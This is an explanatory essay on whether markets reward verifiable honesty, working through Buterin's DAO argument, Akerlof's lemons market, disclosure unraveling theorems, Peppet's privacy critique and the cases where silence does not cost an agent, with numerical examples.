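# Economic selection pressure toward honesty: would agents that refuse transparency lose out to verifiably honest rivals?

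## What exactly is the claim?

In most dealings one side knows something that the other would like to know. A car seller knows whether the car has been in a crash, and a builder knows whether he used cheap cement. Economists call this asymmetric information, and they call the hidden fact about an agent its type. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program that acts for someone. Its type may be a quality, such as the car's condition, or a disposition, such as the builder's readiness to cheat when nobody is looking.

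People who cannot tell whether an agent is honest have reason to prefer one that can prove it. If some agents can, those that refuse inspection may lose business to those that accept it, until refusing loses so much business that hardly any agent can keep doing it. The idea has roots in economics and moral philosophy, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin stated a version of it clearly enough to analyze.

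### Buterin's argument

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. Ethereum also runs programs, and its supporters hoped to use it to run decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose public code would fix how they spend money and make decisions. In *Superrationality and DAOs*, Buterin (2015) asked why any organisation would "voluntarily weaken itself" by showing its code to competitors who still operate in secret. He warned that the post contained "crazy ideas" and that readers should not assume he thought it more likely right than wrong.

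His answer starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and without consulting, whether to cooperate or defect. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used these sums:

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $5 | $1 |

Defecting brings $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Because defecting is better either way, two players who both reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises whatever the exact amounts, as long as defecting against a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating with a defector.

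Buterin's example is Alice, who is selling bad lemons (the fruit) in a market too crowded for anyone to keep track of reputations. She charges $5 a lemon and spends $1 on costs, so she makes $4 on each. The customer throws the lemon away and has wasted $5. Each sale leaves the two of them $1 worse off in total, but Alice still sells because she makes a profit.

Yet people often do behave decently in Alice's position. Buterin's explanation is that humans are "leaky": their faces and habits reveal some of what goes on inside them. He also borrows the economist David Friedman's idea that faking honesty is harder than being honest. Suppose each player can tell to some degree whether the other is virtuous. A virtuous player, or conditional cooperator, tries to find out, cooperates with other virtuous players and defects against everyone else. An opportunist cheats whenever it expects to gain.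 With Hofstadter's payoffs and perfect reading, two conditional cooperators get $3 each, but if either player is an opportunist, both get $1. Buterin concludes that the virtuous agent does at least as well as the opportunist "in all cases".

That is too strong. He assumed only some accuracy in reading others, and a conditional cooperator who mistakes an opportunist for a friend gets nothing while the opportunist collects $5. Buterin partly concedes the point when he says the system's main defect among humans is people who can convincingly fake friendliness. How much misreading the strategy can withstand will depend on how common such people are and how much they take when they succeed.

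The word "superrationality" in Buterin's title can mislead. Hofstadter coined it for players who never examine each other. He argued that two ideal reasoners with the same problem must reach the same answer, so either both cooperate and get $3 each or both defect and get $1 each, which makes cooperating the better choice. Buterin's players cooperate because they have examined the other party, so his argument depends on how good that examination is.

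He adds that large organisations have made that examination harder. A company's marketing department can present a friendly image while another department deals with customers, and neither has to know what the factory dumps in the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may instead be easier to read than a person, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Neither source offers data, and the answer surely varies from firm to firm.

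Outsiders can read all of a DAO's code, not just what leaks out. This also helps with a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about visible intentions. Even if I can see that you now intend to cooperate, I may doubt that you will go through with it once breaking your word benefits you more. Code that nobody can change rules out a later change of mind, but somebody usually can change it. Buterin grants that outsiders still can't read the people behind a DAO, and that the simplest DAOs, which can adjust only a few of their own settings, often depend on upgrades from outside.

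In his last step, organisations open themselves up so that others will trust them, and those that stay closed are excluded from the economic benefits of a "circle of trust". Unlike in the earlier game, players can now decline to play. Game theorists study this as the optional prisoner's dilemma, in which staying out pays more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation. Suppose it pays $2. Dealing with a cooperator pays at least $3 and dealing with a cheat at most $1, so a known cheat finds no partners and makes $2 instead of the $5 it might have made. All the pressure on closed organisations comes from others' ability to refuse to deal with them.

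The pressure disappears where people can't refuse to deal with someone, and Buterin admits this about public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone whether or not they paid. Suppose ten people have $10 each, and a common fund triples whatever they put in and pays it out equally to all ten. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with $30. If one person holds back, the nine contributors end with $27 and the tenth with $37. Even if the nine know exactly what sort of person the tenth is, this doesn't help them, because they can't withhold that person's share.

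This includes some of the cases Buterin began with. One is a $1,000 donation to Bitcoin development that would bring $10 to each of 100,000 people. Another is a factory owner who saves $1,000 by dumping toxic waste and costs 100,000 neighbours $10 each. Open books would expose the owner, but a customer who then avoids the factory bears all the inconvenience, while the entire town shares the cleaner water. The mechanism is much better suited to preventing fraud between buyer and seller than harm to third parties.

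Public code did not settle the matter for DAOs either. In The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), Buterin calls the current design, in which holders of a digital token vote, inefficient and vulnerable to capture. He wants new designs that give more attention to privacy, using tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

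### The market for lemons

Buterin thinks his mechanism clearly applies to problems of asymmetric information. The standard model of such problems comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses the American slang for bad cars. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, presents a version with two quality levels that is easy to illustrate with numbers.

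Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to its owner. Every car should be sold, because each sale would create a gain of $2,000. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. If half are bad, a car picked at random is worth $7,000 to a buyer on average, so no buyer will pay more than that. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they don't sell. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price settles between $2,000 and $4,000.

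If one in four cars is a lemon, a random car is worth $8,500 on average, and owners of good cars still sell, though for at least $1,500 less than their cars are worth to buyers. With these values, good cars leave the market once more than a third of the cars are lemons.

Akerlof's original example is harsher. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below *p*. The average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. A price above 2 brings out no better cars, because there are none. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

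Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the cheated buyer's loss and the legitimate business that never takes place, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". Left alone, then, a market of this kind selects against honest sellers, and a theory that honesty wins has to explain what reverses the pressure.

Reliable inspection reports could solve this problem. If owners of good cars can show one, they can ask up to $10,000, and buyers will begin to wonder about any seller without one. But most of the other remedies Akerlof lists don't require the seller to allow inspection. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by no longer buying the brand. These remedies are alternatives to transparency, so an agent who refuses inspection but offers a good guarantee may lose nothing.

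### Honesty, openness and proof

Buterin's argument moves from honesty to openness, but an agent can have one without the other. Honesty means not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false, whether by lying or by a misleading choice of true statements. Transparency means letting others inspect one's records, reasoning, code or dispositions. A doctor who keeps patients' secrets can be honest without being transparent. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that transparency destroys secrecy but may do little against deception, and can even encourage it, because people who know that the public will read everything they write "may massage the truth". She gives the example of head teachers and employers who write bland references that tell the reader nothing. If she is right, strong market pressure for openness could reduce candour. On her account, trust is supported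 instead by the chance to trace a particular claim to its source and check it.

Verifiable disclosure differs from cheap talk in that the listener can check it. Making a cheap-talk claim does not itself affect the speaker's payoff, but the claim can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing how able she is. In their first case, the demanding job is worth 2 to her if she is able and 0 if she is not, while the easy job is worth 0 to her if she is able and 1 if she is not. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can learn her ability by asking her. In their second case, the demanding job is worth 2 to her whatever her ability, so she would claim to be able either way and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

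The claim "I am honest" is usually unverifiable, and an opportunist wants a trading partner to believe it as much as an honest agent does. A sender can withhold a verifiable disclosure but cannot fake it. Paul Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) examines what buyers should infer when sellers leave out such information, since the omission can suggest that it is unfavorable.

Selection also differs from an incentive. Suppose a town introduces reliable inspections for used cars. One dealer who used to hide faults starts repairing them because the report would show them. That dealer has responded to an incentive. Another keeps hiding faults, loses customers and closes, while an honest rival opens a second branch. This is selection, because the mix of dealers has changed without either dealer becoming more honest. The average car improves in both cases, so an observer cannot tell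 from the average which has happened. The difference matters a good deal if the inspections later stop, because the reformed dealer would have every reason to hide faults again, whereas the bankrupt one would already be out of business.

### Three claims in one

With these distinctions in hand, the argument splits into three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Refusing disclosure is costly.
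2. Honest dispositions spread at the expense of dishonest ones.
3. The honesty of today's successful agents is a cause of their success.

The claim about disclosure is about what happens to an agent who stays closed. Testing it requires comparing closed and open agents who are otherwise alike, since a bad firm that hides its records may suffer because it is bad rather than because it hides them. Laboratory experiments can do this because the experimenter assigns the types. Markets can come close when a new rule forces some sellers to disclose and spares others. Customers must also be able to go elsewhere, since O'Neill points out that when people cannot opt out, their behaviour is poor evidence that they trust anyone.

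Even if agents that refuse transparency lose out, dishonest agents might still flourish by disclosing only the parts of their business that look clean. The claim that honest dispositions spread therefore needs its own evidence. Models can show when an honest disposition earns more than a dishonest one. Testing whether honesty spreads then means counting which agents enter a market, grow, fail or are imitated. Counting the firms that publish reports would measure only openness. Honest dispositions could also spread where silence carries no penalty, for instance in a village where everyone can judge everyone else's character well enough without asking for documents.

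The causal claim is about the past, and it is the easiest to believe on thin evidence. Buterin says that cooperation through mutual reading has arguably been a bedrock of human society for ten thousand years, but gives no data. Even a firm correlation between honesty and success would leave other explanations open. Rich firms may be honest because they can afford to be, or patient owners may produce both the honesty and the profits. Undetected cheats will also appear in the data as honest successes.

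Akerlof's account of Indian industry shows how hard it is to tell whether honesty caused a firm's success. He writes that where outside investors risked losing their money to fraud, some firms built a reputation for honest dealing and earned extra profit from it, while others raised money within their own community, whose ties kept people honest. A firm of the second kind might have prospered because it was honest, or because the same ties brought it capital and contacts. Separating these explanations would require a case in which honesty changed and everything else stayed the same.

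## Why would silence count as an admission?

The claim that agents lose out by refusing disclosure rests on a result that several economists reached between 1978 and 1981. In Akerlof's car market, owners of good cars keep them because they can get only an average price. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if these sellers can certify their quality instead of leaving. Those above the average certify, which lowers the average quality of the rest, and the process "unravels from the top down", which economists have since called unraveling.

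*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) gave the usual illustration, a crate of oranges. The buyer knows the crate holds at most 100 but can't open it before shipping, because the fruit would rot. The seller may keep quiet about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer will count the oranges on arrival. A seller with 100 oranges says so, since silence would bring a lower price. A silent seller can then have at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to a single orange.

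### Five sellers

Suppose five sellers each have one item, and the items are worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to any buyer. Each seller knows what their item is worth, but buyers know only that there is one item at each value. Any seller can prove their item's value with a free certificate that nobody can forge. Buyers bid against each other, so they pay full value for a certified item and the average value of all the uncertified items for one whose seller stays silent.

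| Round | Silent at the start | Price of a silent seller's item | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | $60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | $40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | $30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | $20 | nobody |

In round 1, the owner of the $60 item gets $60 with or without showing a certificate, and so has no reason to show one. Once the two best sellers have left the pool, silence pays only $40, and the certificate becomes worth showing. The owner of the $20 item never gains from showing a certificate, because it would bring $20 and silence pays at least that much in every round. By the end, though, silence identifies this seller as surely as a certificate would. Georgiadis reaches the same result in *Module 13*, a set of university lecture notes, by considering the sellers one at a time from best to worst.

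The rounds are only a teaching device, because in the formal models buyers think through the whole chain before anyone speaks. The chain can't stop early because the average value of a mixed pool is always below that of its best member, who therefore gains by leaving. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result differently, and the same numbers can illustrate his proof. Each seller can get at least the item's true value by revealing everything, so the five together must receive at least $300. The goods are worth $300 in total, so buyers who judge correctly on average pay no more than that. No seller can therefore get more than the item's true value by hiding something.

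### What the result assumes

The argument depends on several conditions.

- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers can check what the seller discloses. They may do so after the sale, as with the oranges, if the seller has to answer for a false statement.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom's model goes further, because his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
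- Buyers draw the right inference from silence.
- Every seller wants buyers to think the item better than they otherwise would, and buyers know this. Milgrom's salesman, for instance, earns a commission that rises with the amount he sells.

The condition about inference also assumes that buyers listen to sellers. Milgrom points out that his game has another equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), where the buyer resolves to ignore everything the salesman says and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, even an unexpected one.

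These conditions are hard to meet. Janssen and Roy (2011) observe in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* that firms seldom disclose voluntarily, even when they have cheap and credible ways to do so.

### Why it works on opportunists

The argument works even if the seller has no scruples. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) deliberately chose the seller with the strongest motive to mislead, a monopolist who sells to each customer only once. He sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and he can say anything true about the number in a box or say nothing. If he says "at least six", a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the customer assumes that the box is empty. Vague truths earn him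 no more than exact ones, so he may as well state the number. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Grossman concludes that when disclosure is free, a law that compels it adds nothing to a law against lying. He urges extreme caution about this conclusion because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

The result is less encouraging for anyone looking for honest partners than it sounds, because an opportunist with an $80 item shows the certificate for the same reason a scrupulous seller would. A customer who reads an agent's open books learns what is in them but very little about the character of whoever opened them. Buterin's circle of trust could fill with opportunists whose records happen to be good. An honest seller who keeps quiet on principle, on the other hand, does badly. If the owner of the $100 item withholds the certificate because she considers it private,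 buyers who reason like Grossman's will offer $20.

Sellers can still be selective about what they show when buyers are skeptical. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer has time to take in only some of the seller's data, say three test results out of ten. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the seller shows the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst one shown. The selection doesn't fool this buyer, but it would fool a more trusting one who took the three results as typical.

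### What disclosure leaves untouched

Unraveling brings out facts that exist at the time of the sale and that someone can prove. A builder can produce receipts for the cement in his last ten houses, but no document proves what he will pour into the next one after the client has paid. An opportunist who has so far found it worthwhile to behave can show the same receipts as an honest builder. A clean record is therefore only indirect evidence about a disposition to cheat, the trait that matters most in this debate.

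Milgrom treats unseen effort as a separate problem. An owner who hires an agent can see the profit, but profit depends on luck as well as on the agent's effort. If the owner could see the effort, the contract could specify how hard the agent must work, for a fixed fee. Because the owner can't, the agent's pay has to depend on results, so the agent bears some of the bad luck. Opening the agent's records before the two sign a contract would not remove this difficulty.

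Grossman's analysis of warranties fills part of the gap. Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to its buyer if it works and $400 if it breaks down. A seller who promises to pay $600 after a breakdown leaves the buyer with $1,000 of value either way, so the buyer doesn't need to know how reliable the machine is. If buyers dislike risk, no other contract can make both sides better off than this one. A seller who prefers to offer less cover must expect to gain at the buyer's expense, so a skeptical buyer again treats holding back as an admission and refuses. But this works only if both sides can see that the machine has broken, because a cheat whose victims never discover their loss could offer a generous guarantee at no cost. Grossman also assumes that the buyer's carelessness doesn't contribute to breakdowns.

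The theorem explains how buyers can distinguish sellers by quality, which Grossman takes as fixed. In the example, the owner of the $20 item still sells it, for $20. The theorem doesn't address whether the low price makes such sellers improve or drives them out.

### Peppet's personal prospectus

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applied this reasoning to people, where it is more contentious than in a market for apples. Peppet distinguishes two ways of dealing with a stranger. A lender, for example, can sort applicants by collecting data about them from elsewhere and guessing who will repay, or the applicants can signal by supplying proof themselves. Privacy scholars had worried mostly about sorting, and about the "digital dossier" that companies compile on people without their involvement. Peppet argued that checking facts was becoming so cheap that signaling would spread, and that it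 threatened privacy in a way the field had ignored.

He imagines a "personal prospectus", a collection of verified information about oneself that one can share at the click of a button. Some of it would come from sensors in a car or on a wrist, and the rest from institutions that already hold records. A loan applicant who reports a salary of $100,000 would let the lender confirm it directly with her employer's computer, and she could share her record of past loan payments in the same way. Courts, universities, hospitals and tax offices could confirm other facts.

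Peppet found parts of this metaphorical prospectus already in use. One driver, Tom Goodwin, let Progressive Insurance monitor his car in return for up to 25 percent off his premium if he drove carefully and rarely after midnight. Another insurer, AnPac, gave a discount to teenagers whose parents tracked their driving. AnPac never received the data, because the family's willingness to use the device was evidence enough. The 2010 US health care law let employers give workers who met health targets a reward worth up to 30 percent of the cost of their coverage. Job applicants could add a verified drug test to their résumé through a company called MyBackgroundCheck.com. In one New York case, an employee accepted a work phone that some colleagues had turned down, and lost his job when its location data contradicted his time records.

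These arrangements were mostly voluntary, but Peppet's central claim is that they won't stay that way. Good drivers accept the monitor for the discount. The insurer then has reason to think worse of drivers who refuse it, so drivers with middling records accept it to avoid suspicion. Eventually the discount works as a penalty on drivers who want privacy. A company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, was counting on this effect. Its development chief, Jeff Carter, predicted that everyone would join because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

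In the five-seller example, the owner of the $40 item gets $60 while everyone is silent. Once other sellers have shown their certificates, silence would get him only $30, so he is right to show his own and get $40. His consent is odd because nobody forced him to disclose, yet other people's choices left him $20 worse off.

Peppet concludes that privacy law has been relying on the wrong remedy, which is usually to give people control over their own data. If a woman controls her medical records, an insurer can ask her for them and draw conclusions if she refuses. The judge Richard Posner had made the same argument earlier and thought it showed that legal protection of privacy was futile. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary where the assumptions hold, and Peppet's argument implies that a law merely permitting silence is useless under the same conditions.

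### Is forced openness a harm?

Peppet sets out the case against his own position. A bad driver who conceals his habits pays too little, and careful drivers make up the difference. Peppet also quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that when lenders and employers can't tell people apart, it becomes a little easier to default, embezzle or shirk. Monitoring can also improve behaviour. Goodwin said he drove better because he knew the insurer was watching. Verified records can also correct false ones, and Peppet reports that a quarter of credit reports contain serious errors.

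Disclosure partly benefits society and partly just moves money between sellers. In the example, buyers pay $300 in total both before and after the unraveling, but $60 of it shifts from the two worst sellers to the two best. Disclosure creates wealth only when it changes what people do, for instance by keeping good sellers in a market they would have left or by getting bad ones to improve. A driving monitor might do both. A genetic test can't improve anyone's genes, but it could persuade some healthy people to buy insurance they would otherwise think overpriced.

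Peppet admits that the harm of coerced disclosure is difficult to state exactly. His most vivid evidence is a student's complaint that another woman applying for the same jobs told every interviewer she did not want children in the next five years, which pressured the other women to say something similar, true or not. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the claim is cheap talk that no employer can check. That makes the example more troubling, since the pressure to speak arose anyway and rewarded women who were willing to lie.

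Peppet also draws on legal scholars, including Julie Cohen and Paul Schwartz, who argue that people need some freedom from scrutiny to develop as individuals and to take part in democracy. If they are right, society loses something even when each disclosure benefits the person who makes it.

The privacy objection seems weak where the hidden fact is cheating, because hardly anyone would defend a right to conceal fraud from its victim. It is stronger against the means of proof, which can expose the private lives of honest people as much as those of cheats. For example, an employee who wants to show that she was at work may have to hand over her location history, which also reveals her visits to a clinic or a union meeting.

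The pressure may also be one-sided. Insurers and employers know how to interpret a refusal, but many consumers don't, so Peppet expects that firms will often get individuals to disclose information without having to disclose their own. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2012, proposed that companies and governments meet the same standards of openness they impose on everyone else.

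### Can the law stop it?

Peppet examines three kinds of legal rule, which he calls "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use".

A "don't ask" rule forbids the question. US law, for example, bars employers from asking job applicants about disabilities. Applicants with a favourable answer weaken the rule by volunteering it, because employers then draw their own conclusions about those who stay silent.

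A "don't tell" rule forbids people to disclose the information. For example, banks may not publicise the results of regulators' examinations, because healthy banks would announce theirs and customers would leave the rest before regulators could help. Peppet doubts that such rules could work for individuals. In the United States they would conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, and people find substitutes for the forbidden information. Some colleges, for instance, promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid, but they can still favour those who apply early and commit to attend. Students who need aid tend to avoid that commitment because it stops them from comparing offers.

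A "don't use" rule forbids acting on information, no matter how it was obtained. Judges must tell juries not to hold a defendant's refusal to testify against him, and a 2008 law bars US health insurers from using genetic information. Peppet thinks these rules offer the best protection. If silence can't be penalized, nobody has to speak. But Congress considered the genetics law for more than a decade before passing it, and many people doubted that regulators could fully enforce it. Such rules are also paternalistic, since they block a deal that both sides want. A ban on using data from blood sugar monitors would protect diabetics with poor readings but deny the most careful patients their discount.

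A "don't use" rule would hold every price in the five-seller market at $60. It would also bring back Akerlof's problem if the best sellers could leave. Without the $100 item, the average falls to $50, which gives the owner of the $80 item more reason to leave too. The rule is safer where people can't easily leave the pool. Pasquale instead suggests reducing what people stand to lose, noting that health privacy matters less once insurers have to cover everyone, including people who are already ill.

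Peppet expects the strongest opposition to come from people with good records, who are likely to be educated and affluent and want credit for what they can prove. Each small step toward disclosure will also look reasonable on its own. He is somewhat hopeful because some legislatures have acted quickly. California, New York and Connecticut restricted the tracking of rental cars soon after the first complaints, and several states barred employers from requiring workers to have a radio tag implanted. But no state stopped workers from volunteering for one, and voluntary disclosure is enough to start unraveling.

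## When can an agent stay silent without losing?

Unraveling can stop partway or never start. Economists have described several situations in which a silent agent does at least as well as it would by disclosing. Cheaper proof would end some of these situations but not others.

### Proof that costs money

Take the five sellers again, and suppose that a certificate costs $25 instead of nothing.

| Round | Silent at the start | Price of a silent seller's item | Who discloses |
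|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | $60 | 100, who keeps $75 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | $50 | 80, who keeps $55 |
| 3 | 20, 40, 60 | $40 | nobody, since 60 would keep only $35 |

The owner of the $20 item now gets $40 for it, because buyers can't tell it from the $60 one. The two sellers who certify spend $50 between them, so the five together take home $250 instead of $300. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, points out that disclosure doesn't raise a firm's expected price, so the cost is a pure loss to the firm. The firm would commit in advance never to disclose if it could.

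This example is based on Verrecchia's 1983 model. As described in *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025), a manager who knows what a firm is worth wants to sell it for as much as possible, and disclosing its value costs *c*. The manager discloses only if the value is above a threshold *x*. At the threshold, disclosing and staying silent pay the same, so *x* − *c* equals the average value of all firms below *x*. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is *x*/2 and the threshold is 2*c*. The bottom 10 percent of firms therefore stay silent when the cost is 0.05, and all of them do when it is 0.5.

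The five-seller market has a second possible outcome. If buyers assume from the start that a silent seller's item is worth either $20 or $40, they pay $30 for it. The owner of the $60 item then prefers to certify and keep $35, which makes the buyers' assumption correct. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, argue that a market would settle on the outcome with less disclosure. Only the owners of the three cheapest items would gain if buyers paid $40 for a silent seller's item. Buyers who work this out have reason to believe that the silent sellers are those three, whose items are worth $40 on average, but that is a lot of reasoning to expect of buyers.

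Bertomeu and his co-authors also show that complete unraveling is possible if and only if every seller's value, minus that seller's cost of disclosure, is at least the value of the worst item. The example fails this condition because the owner of the $40 item would keep only $15 after certifying, less than the $20 he would get if buyers mistook his item for the worst one. A disclosure cost doesn't always rule out unraveling, though. If the certifier instead charged half of whatever an item was worth above $20, the owner of the $40 item would pay $10 and keep $30, and all five sellers could disclose. Even then, there may also be an outcome in which some sellers stay silent.

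### Innocent silence

In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, the cost of disclosure varies from firm to firm, and outsiders can't see it. At the extreme, some firms can disclose for free and others can't disclose at all because they have nothing to show, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. Dye introduced this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

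Suppose a share *q* of sellers has no evidence and no way to prove the lack of it. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure is free. Sellers with evidence show it if their quality is above a threshold *y*. The pool of silent agents then contains

- sellers without evidence, who make up a share *q* of all sellers and have an average quality of 1/2, and
- sellers who are hiding, who make up a share (1 − *q*)*y* and have an average quality of *y*/2.

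Buyers pay the average quality of this pool:

price of silence = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*y*²/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*]

A seller exactly at the threshold gets *y* by disclosing and must do equally well by hiding, so the price of silence equals *y*. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and then by 2 gives

*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*² = 2*qy* + 2(1 − *q*)*y*²

which simplifies to *q*(1 − *y*)² = *y*². Taking square roots gives √*q*(1 − *y*) = *y*, and so

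*y* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If *q* is 0.01, *y* is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. So when one seller in a hundred has nothing to show, about 9 percent of the others can hide.

Suppose 10,000 sellers have goods worth between $0 and $100. A hundred have no evidence of what their goods are worth, and 900 of the other 9,900 hide theirs. All 1,000 silent sellers get about $9 each. Those who hide evidence gain less than $5 each on average. The sellers without evidence make this hiding possible, but they lose about $41 each because their goods are worth $50 on average. The share of the others who can hide is roughly the square root of the share without evidence, so it shrinks slowly. If the share without evidence falls a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the share who can hide falls only about ninefold, to 1 percent.

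The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has evidence but never shows it, whether or not it is favorable. Smith mentions managers who don't care about the share price, and someone who keeps records private on principle is in the same position. If such people are no better or worse than average, a few of them can make silence safe for many others with something to hide.

Innocent silence is plausible only where outsiders can't be sure that evidence exists. Smith suggests that drug trials fit this condition well, because investors don't know when results arrive. Earnings forecasts fit less well, since a firm always knows something about its own earnings. Jiang adds that hiding gets harder as an earnings announcement approaches and investors become surer that the manager has the figures. Bad news from another source can also prompt a manager to disclose. Jung and Kwon observe that a manager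 who then reveals that matters are not as bad as investors feared must have been withholding the information.

Making quality easier to prove does little for this problem unless it helps people who have no proof to get some. Outsiders mainly need to know who has evidence. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, presents a model in which firms hide less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A public register of drug trials, for instance, would show which companies have results to report before anyone sees them.

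### Price wars

A good firm may keep quiet about its quality even if proof is free and everyone knows the firm has that proof. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) models two firms at opposite ends of a street. Some customers care a great deal about quality, and others are content with anything adequate.

Suppose the firms are restaurants, A and B, with no costs. A hundred customers live evenly along the street, and walking its full length is as unpleasant as paying $10. High quality is worth $8 more than low quality to the demanding customers, who live mostly near B. Both kitchens are excellent, but only B has proved it. If A proves it too, then under Hotz and Xiao's formulas both restaurants charge $10 and earn $500. If A says nothing and customers assume that its kitchen is average, A charges about $11.80 and earns $560, while B charges about $13.20 and earns $693.

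Once both restaurants have proved their quality, they differ only in location, so a small price cut by one draws customers from the other. While A is silent, demanding customers have a reason to stay with B and the rest are content with A, so each restaurant gains less from cutting its price. Whether A does better by staying silent depends on where the demanding customers live. If they are spread evenly along the street, A earns only $436 by staying silent, so it prefers to disclose.

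In this equilibrium, A would stay silent even if its kitchen were bad, so customers are right to treat its silence as uninformative. The exception depends on customers treating it that way. Hotz and Xiao concede that in other equilibria customers take silence as proof of low quality, so A has to disclose and the price war follows. They think the exception may help explain why industries resist compulsory disclosure, as American car dealers did in 1976 when they lobbied successfully against federal inspection rules for used cars.

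### Being known too well

Peppet's careful drivers gain from being monitored because they can take their good records to another insurer. A customer who faces only one seller may gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) considers a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her before a monopolist sets a price. If she proves that it is worth $80, the monopolist charges $80 and she gains nothing by buying it.

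Suppose a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers' values for it run evenly from $0 to $100. If nobody discloses anything, the monopolist does best by charging $50. A buyer who values the product at $40 could prove it, but she would then pay $40 and be no better off. Proving only that her value is between $30 and $45 wouldn't help either if the monopolist skeptically assumed the top of that range and charged $45. The same kind of skepticism that forced Grossman's apple seller to disclose therefore gives this buyer no reason to.

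Partial disclosure can also last. Suppose buyers who value a product below $50 prove only that. The monopolist charges them $25 and still charges everyone else $50. Buyers who value the product between $25 and $50 now buy it, and the monopolist also earns more.

Ali and colleagues prove that a great many such arrangements are stable. Voluntary disclosure can produce almost any division of the gains that some rule for releasing information, fixed in advance, could produce. They assume that

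- the sender never gains from being fully known;
- every possible statement has a "worst-case type", which nobody who could make the statement would want to be taken for; and
- there are many types, and slight changes in the receiver's beliefs can stand in for one another without much effect on the outcome.

The result also applies to a monopoly insurer. If it lets customers voluntarily share genetic test results, they could end up better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium follows.

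The exception depends on bargaining power. A supplier that opens its books to show it is honest also reveals its production costs. This may do no harm if several customers want the goods, but a single dominant customer can push the price down until the supplier barely covers those costs. A supplier facing such a customer may therefore refuse inspection even if it has never cheated anyone.

Silence can also survive when the other side has few choices. In the simplest example in Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), *Withholding Verifiable Information*, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a seller profits only if the buyer takes a product with an add-on, which she does if she expects quality of at least 3/4. Every seller above 1/2 can prove only that its quality is above 1/2. The average quality of these sellers is 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on from all of them, twice as many as if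 every seller had revealed its exact quality. The best sellers have no reason to prove more because they already make the sale. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, but not the only one. Many decisions about whom to trust are similar because the only choice is whether to deal with someone.

### Secrets and weak points

Records that prove an agent's honesty may also contain information that a rival could use. Smith explains that the effect of disclosure on competition depends on what a firm's good news means for other firms. A firm that proves it has found a cheaper way to make its product discourages rivals, so it has good reason to disclose it. But if a firm proves that demand is strong, it may attract new competitors, so it may prefer to say nothing.

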